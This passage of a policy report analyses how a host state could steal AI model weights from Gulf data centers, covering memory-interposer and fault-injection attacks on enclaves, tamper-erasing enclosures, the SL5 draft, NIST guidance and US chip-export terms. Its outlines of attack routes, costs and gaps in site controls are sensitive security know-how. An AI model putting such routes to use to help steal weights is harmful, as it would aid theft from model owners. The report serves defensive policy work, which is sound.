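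With that arrangement, neither TEE.fail nor DDRop would get the weights by attacking the server's memory modules. A forged report from an Intel processor would be useless too, because the owner's key server would require a signature from the accelerator. Attackers would then have to target the accelerator's own attestation key, which is much better protected in a chip with memory in the same package than it would be in a server with removable memory. But researchers have spent over a decade attacking Intel's and AMD's processors and far less time on accelerators, so a lack of published breaks is weak evidence that accelerators are secure.

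Dhar and colleagues' design for whole data centers instead uses a separate controller, on a chip of less than half a square millimeter, to protect accelerators that have no enclaves of their own. The design slowed AI and storage work by 1.5% to 5% on average. Every job still needs an enclave on a main processor, for which they suggest AMD's SEV-SNP. They assume that the processor's memory encryption will resist physical attackers, an assumption the interposer attacks have since undermined.

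### Enclosures that erase keys

Banks keep signing keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering. Typically, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuit board, and a battery powers sensors even when the device is unplugged. Cutting the mesh, or chilling the device to preserve its memory, triggers the erasure. An enclosure like this would stop every interposer in the published experiments, because reaching the memory slots would erase the keys.

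The attestation key in an Intel or AMD processor derives from fuses in the chip, which cutting the power doesn't erase. An AI server that used the idea would therefore need a second key, held in memory that its enclosure can wipe, and the owner's key server would have to require signatures from both keys. A host that opened the box could still attack the processor, but the processor's signature alone would no longer release the weights.

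Larger hardware is harder to protect from physical tampering. A security module uses little power, so its maker can fill it with resin, but a rack of 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts. The rack's enclosure also needs openings for coolant pipes, power lines and network cables, and a probe could enter through any of them.

Dhar and colleagues propose enclosing part of a rack in a container with pressure and vibration sensors that reset the machines inside if somebody tampers with it. Vibration from pumps and fans could also trigger the sensors, and in the UAE a nearby explosion could trigger them in every container in a data hall. The owner would then have to decide whether to issue new keys to hundreds of machines it could no longer monitor.

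They dismiss HETEE, an earlier design that put processors and GPUs together in a hardened case, as impractical for a cloud, partly because customers couldn't share the machines inside. That objection matters less for a frontier model, because the company running it would fill whole racks and wouldn't want to share them.

Repairs are a bigger problem. If each of 1,000 servers fails once a year, somebody has to open nearly three a day. The host's technicians can't do it, because opening a server erases its keys and only the owner should be able to restore them. The owner could leave broken servers switched off until its own staff visit. On average, about 4% of the servers would be idle with monthly visits and about 12% with quarterly visits. That is expensive, but an owner might accept it for its most valuable model. The owner could also enclose only the boards that hold the main processors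 and their memory, and leave GPUs outside the enclosure if their in-package memory is encrypted.

### Attacks that would remain

| Measure | Status | Published attacks it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check values without freshness | On sale in some Intel servers | DDRop's attack on another customer's enclave | Replay of old data with its old check value; dictionaries of ciphertext; DDRop's forged attestation |
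| Version numbers with a tree | Sold in early SGX, absent from current server enclaves | WireTap, TEE.fail, Battering RAM, DDRop | Address patterns, as in Membuster |
| Encrypted GPU memory and links | On sale in Blackwell | None yet; it guards against taps on the links | A forged report from the main processor |
| Encryption across a rack | Announced for Rubin | Unclear for the main processors' memory | Replay, if the encryption lacks freshness |
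| Accelerator that trusts no main processor | Research (Ascend-CC) | TEE.fail and DDRop on the server's memory | Attacks on the accelerator's own key |
| Enclosure that erases keys | On sale for small modules; a research proposal for racks | Any interposer installed after sealing | Holes for pipes and cables; tampering before sealing |

None of these measures removes flaws in software or firmware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no extra hardware. A malicious host changes the routing inside the processor so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The startup checks pass, but the tables that protect enclave memory are never set up, so the host can read that memory or forge attestation reports. A tree in the memory controller would not obviously help, because the misdirected writes never reach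 the controller.

Fault injection makes a chip skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned firmware. The attacker briefly drops the supply voltage or fires an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used voltage glitches to run their own code on AMD's security processor and extract attestation keys. Better memory encryption does not prevent this, because the attack targets the chip's logic. Chip makers can add voltage sensors and repeat important checks, and an enclosure would keep the attacker away from the board, though the host would still supply the electricity.

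Chip-level probing is harder. A laboratory can open a processor, thin the silicon, and use an ion beam and an electron microscope to read fuses or reach internal wires. Each attempt may ruin a chip, but a host with thousands of servers can lose many chips and keep trying. The price might not stop it either, since in the earlier cost example a $10 million rig brought the cost of the theft to only about 2% of the cost of training the model. The protection comes mainly from the time and rare skills the work takes, and the missing points on the Common Criteria scale would have to come from those two factors.

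All of this assumes that the machine was sound when it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that an attacker could plant an interposer or swap in modified memory modules during transit or installation. Dhar and colleagues exclude hidden hardware circuits from their threat model. A model owner could reduce this risk by buying the servers itself, inspecting them in the United States, and sealing them in enclosures that stay powered throughout the journey. The host would then have to corrupt a supplier before the inspection, which is much harder than tampering with a shipment at a port it controls.

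## How security standards and data center proposals deal with physical access

No AI server on sale combines memory encryption that detects replay, an accelerator whose security depends on no other chip, and an enclosure that erases its keys when tampered with. Until one does, anyone who wants to place a model abroad has to write security requirements around today's hardware. They have known since autumn 2025 that a cheap interposer can defeat that hardware, and several official bodies and research groups have published guidance since then. The most demanding guidance deals with physical access mainly by keeping attackers out of the building, which works only if the people who control the building are on the model owner's side.

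### Government guidance on enclaves

The French agency ANSSI was the most direct, in a position paper dated October 1, 2025, a few weeks before the TEE.fail disclosure. ANSSI says enclaves make attacks by the host harder but are "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. An operator that follows government orders to steal one company's model fits that description.

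American guidance is vaguer. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a May draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how to run an encrypted AI model in a cloud enclave. Knoll works for Intel, and the demonstration uses an Intel TDX enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Intel's attestation service checks the enclave's evidence, and a key broker compares the result with its policy. A separate key management system then applies its own policy before releasing the model's key. The second policy guards against a mistake in the first, but it probably wouldn't catch a well-forged report, because both systems get all their information about the enclave from the same attestation.

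In the draft, Bartock and colleagues write that attackers face "a substantially higher barrier", which is a claim about how hard an attack is. Elsewhere they give conditional assurances, for example that the key stays inside the enclave "under normal operation" on a patched and attested platform. The Intel server that TEE.fail broke was both patched and attested. Using an interposer is presumably not part of normal operation, but Bartock and colleagues don't say so, and the attackers they name are privileged software and other tenants. They cite three works, none newer than 2022. One is the Confidential Computing Consortium's paper, which lists monitoring the memory bus among the attacks an enclave should generally resist.

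NIST published a broader draft in July 2026, after the American government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) lists model theft among the major threats to such sites, but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, supply chain and staff to a parallel effort. Dividing the work among specialists is sensible, but an interposer attack involves both areas, because someone has to bring the device into the building and attach it to a memory slot. Unless the parallel effort also covers physical access to memory slots, NIST's guidance could omit the attack that matters most for a host state.

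MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American nonprofit research organization, lists the operator among its adversaries, describing it as a malicious insider at the cloud provider or an attacker with privileged access to the infrastructure. Such an insider might have administrative access to the servers, physical access, or both. Enclaves protect well against administrative access but poorly against physical access, so a requirement that uses this definition should specify which kind it means.

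### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center firms. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. Current best practices do not reach that level, according to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group published a first draft of a standard in March 2026.

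*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with expertise years ahead of published research, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. In the earlier example, a host state could steal the weights for about $659,000, so this budget would pay for the theft about 1,500 times. Even a $10 million rig would use only 1% of it. Raising the price of an attack does little against such an opponent, and Thiergart and colleagues instead make a cautious assurance claim, that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" these operations.

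Thiergart and colleagues do not think today's enclaves can support that claim. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, they note, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's enclave to isolate memory and verify code. They want accelerators that protect the model even under physical attack. Tamper protection would have to cover every place where data is unencrypted, including the compute cores, not just the component that stores the keys. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them before the design is final. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

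The rest of the protection comes from the site. The draft bases its building rules on those for the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. The machines that hold the weights sit on an isolated network that the draft calls a "Weight Enclave", which is a guarded part of a facility, not an enclave inside a processor. Most of the site measures would work less well in a country whose government is the suspected thief.

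| Measure in the draft | How it hinders an intruder | What a host state could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Windowless rooms with unbroken walls, radio shielding and interlocking double doors | He can't slip in behind an employee or pick up signals from outside | Order the staff to open the doors, or have a local builder leave a gap |
| Two vetted people in the room at all times, with an escort for everyone else | He needs two accomplices instead of one | Remove both people, or threaten them |
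| Guards who answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets | He has too little time to fit an interposer and restart a server | Tell the guards not to come |
| X-rays and electrical tests of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards | An implant from the supply chain may show up | Install a device after one inspection and remove it before the next |
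| A hardware limit on data leaving the Weight Enclave | He can't send terabytes of weights over the network | Carry a disk out of the building |
| Tamper protection on the accelerators | Opening the hardware may erase the secrets inside | Try to defeat the protection, with plenty of time |

Only the tamper protection does not depend on who controls the building, and it is also the measure that AI companies cannot yet buy.

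The data limit has a further weakness. It protects weights that exist only inside the guarded area, but does little if the operator's ordinary disks hold an encrypted copy, because a thief then needs to send out only the decryption key. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 TB in total, and the limit lets out 5% of that amount in a year, the figure RAND gave as an example in 2024. That is about 3.2 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to send out the weights, but only a hundredth of a second to send out a 32-byte key.

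It would also make a commercial service difficult to run. Text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so 3.2 kilobytes per second is enough for about 800 tokens per second. If each customer receives 50 tokens per second, the site can serve 16 customers at a time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. But they wrote the draft mainly for an AI company that uses its best models internally for research. They prohibit all connections to outside networks, so a Gulf data center that sells access to a model over the internet could not meet the draft as written.

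The draft also does not settle who should judge whether a site complies. The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's. They also leave open how to screen staff who are not American citizens. Their list of attack routes includes physical intrusion and insiders but not a lawful order from the host government, so a company could follow every rule in the draft in Abu Dhabi and still have to let Emirati officials in.

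### RAND's design for inference data centers

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 site that only runs finished models, and argues that companies can build one today with existing technology. RAND is making an assurance claim, since the design is meant to protect models from the most advanced states.

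The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware links that let data through in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible, because a simpler component is easier to prove correct and gives an attacker fewer places to look for mistakes.

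These measures are strongest against network attacks. A hacker in another country can't send commands backward through a diode, but someone standing next to it can run a cable around it. Similarly, a proof about a component relies on the hardware working as described, which tampering can prevent. The design therefore depends on restricted physical access, which RAND lists as an operational constraint, along with limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND recommends these buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the constraints limit wider use.

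An American agency could restrict access to such a building on American soil. In the Gulf, the host state would have to agree to stay out, and the owner would need a way to tell if it broke the agreement. Egan's example of Pine Gap, the treaty-based intelligence site in Australia, suggests that states can reach such agreements. But the United States reached that one with a close ally, for a facility much smaller than a 5-gigawatt campus.

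### Security terms of American chip approvals

The United States briefly had a public rule covering both model weights and the security of foreign data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on closed model weights (those a company keeps to itself) and set baseline security obligations for pre-approved data centers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Those obligations were due to start in January 2026.

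The controls on weights never had any effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and a senior official told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that it "has never been enforced". The controls on weights presumably ended with the rest of the rule.

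On November 19, 2025, three weeks after the TEE.fail disclosure, the US Commerce Department announced that it had approved large chip sales to the Gulf. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each, on condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department told Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, that its export control bureau was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still unsettled. The requirements appear to remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they include enclaves, seals and inspections or deal only with smuggling.

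The July 2026 American rule for the UAE, published in the Federal Register, does not require enclaves, attestation or the protection of model weights. It relies on a list of approved recipients, which includes G42, Core42, eight American companies and Emirati government agencies, among them the defense ministry and armed forces. The provision closest to physical security lets the American companies import equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centers without a license.

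Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and considers American interests and the applicant's record of compliance. That is enough time to check who owns a company, but too little for a laboratory to test whether a server can withstand an attack by a state. The host in the earlier example needed two months to prepare a known attack.

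According to Covington, G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies by then, though they could apply to keep it. Becoming American would give US courts and regulators more power over them and might make their managers less willing to help with a theft, but it would not stop the Emirati state from entering their buildings.

The rule of November 2026 requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers have to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule could stop a Chinese company from using chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, but it doesn't address what the Emirati state could do to a server there.

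The public American terms control who receives the chips and who uses them. They include no claim about whether model weights are safe from theft or how much it would cost to steal them. If a future approval did set a requirement for the weights, its wording would determine what an inspector has to check.

### Requiring certified enclaves

The simplest requirement would name a technology:

> The model owner shall release the decryption key only to enclaves that hold a recognized security certificate and have passed attestation.

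An inspector could check this without visiting the site, by reviewing the product's certificate, the key server's settings and a log of attestation reports, all supplied by the owner. The requirement would stop an operator from running the model on unprotected servers, preserving the protection enclaves give against hackers and administrators.

The word "certificate" causes difficulty because enclaves had none when ANSSI reviewed them, and any that vendors obtain later will cover only the attackers the evaluators considered. A laboratory could certify a server that an interposer defeats if it excluded physical attacks, as AMD and NVIDIA do. If it included them, it would have to refuse the server a high rating, because the interposer attack scored 17 points for a host state that owns the operator. A government that chooses this wording should therefore specify the certificate's scope as well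 as its level.

Even a careful inspector could miss a theft, because a forged report or a key read out of a genuine enclave may leave nothing suspicious in the log. A host state could therefore take the weights and still pass the next inspection.

### Requiring resistance to a named attacker

A stronger requirement would describe the attacker and leave the technology open:

> A state that owns the building, controls the operator's staff and software, has six months and $10 million, and can destroy 20 servers shall not be able to obtain the weights or any key that decrypts them.

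The owner can't support this assurance claim with paperwork alone. An independent laboratory would need to attack the same model of server with the same advantages and fail. The tests that Thiergart and colleagues ask for before a company accepts its accelerators are milder, and a chip could pass them all but still fail against someone who opens it. They check, on a sample of chips, that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

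Even repeated failures in a laboratory can leave a host with a good chance of success. If an attack works on one server in ten and ruins the others, a laboratory that tries it on 30 servers has about a 4% chance of failing every time, so 30 failures are fairly good evidence that the success rate is below one in ten. But if the rate is just under that, a host that can destroy 20 servers has almost an 88% chance of getting the weights. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a hundred, the laboratory would need about 300 failures, which would ruin $120 million worth of AI servers at the $400,000 each assumed earlier. The host would still have up to an 18% chance with 20 servers.

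These figures assume that every attempt is independent and that the laboratory has thought of the right attack. A state with better specialists might find an attack that works every time. Besides test results, the owner would therefore need arguments from the design, such as an explanation of why tapping the memory bus reveals nothing useful and why opening the case erases the keys.

The owner can lower the risk by limiting the number of attempts. If it stops releasing keys to the site after three servers go missing or come back opened, an attack that works one time in ten has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 88%. In a hall where nearly three of 1,000 servers break down every day, the owner's staff would have to collect and examine every broken machine to keep this count accurate.

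Given the published interposer attacks, no server now on sale is likely to meet the requirement. The wording would still be useful, because chip makers would know what to build and officials could not approve a site based only on a product name.

Even if a server met the requirement, the host could spend more than the stated budget or use an attack that was unknown when the server was tested. DDRop appeared 11 months after TEE.fail, so the owner would need to repeat the tests whenever researchers publish a new attack. The requirement covers only what the host can do with the building and the machines in it, not other routes such as recruiting an employee of the AI company.

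### Requiring a stated cost and chance of detection

A government could also accept that theft is possible and set a minimum price and risk:

> Stealing the weights shall cost the host state at least $10 million, and the model owner shall have at least a 20% chance of discovering the theft within 30 days and proving who did it.

This is a numerical claim about the cost of theft. The 20% comes from the earlier deterrence example, which assumes a copy worth $500 million and a 50% chance of punishment. A government with different estimates would choose a different figure.

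Evaluators would estimate in detail what the cheapest known attack would cost, including labor and ruined machines. The interposer attack in the earlier example would cost $659,000, about one-fifteenth of the $10 million minimum. Evaluators would need to update the estimate regularly, because a university could publish a cheaper method and put a Gulf site below the minimum even if nothing at the site had changed.

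The owner could estimate the chance of detection by staging thefts. Its own team would open servers and fit harmless devices without warning the people who watch the seals, cameras and logs. If those people caught only 20% of such attempts on average, they would catch eight or more out of 20 about 3% of the time, so catching eight would be reasonable evidence that the true rate is above 20%.

These trials would measure how well the site detects an intruder, but a host state could do much more than an intruder to hide its tampering, such as delaying the owner's inspectors at the airport. The trials also test only whether the watchers notice tampering, while the requirement is to prove who did it. At Stargate UAE, American employees could run realistic trials and report the results directly to the owner. At a Humain site, the owner would need the operator's permission to run them, and the operator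 would learn which methods of tampering the watchers had missed.

A host state could comply with every condition and still take the weights if it decided the model was worth more than the expected penalty. Because of the requirement, the model owner would know about this risk before shipping the model, so it could keep its most valuable weights at home and send an older or smaller model abroad.
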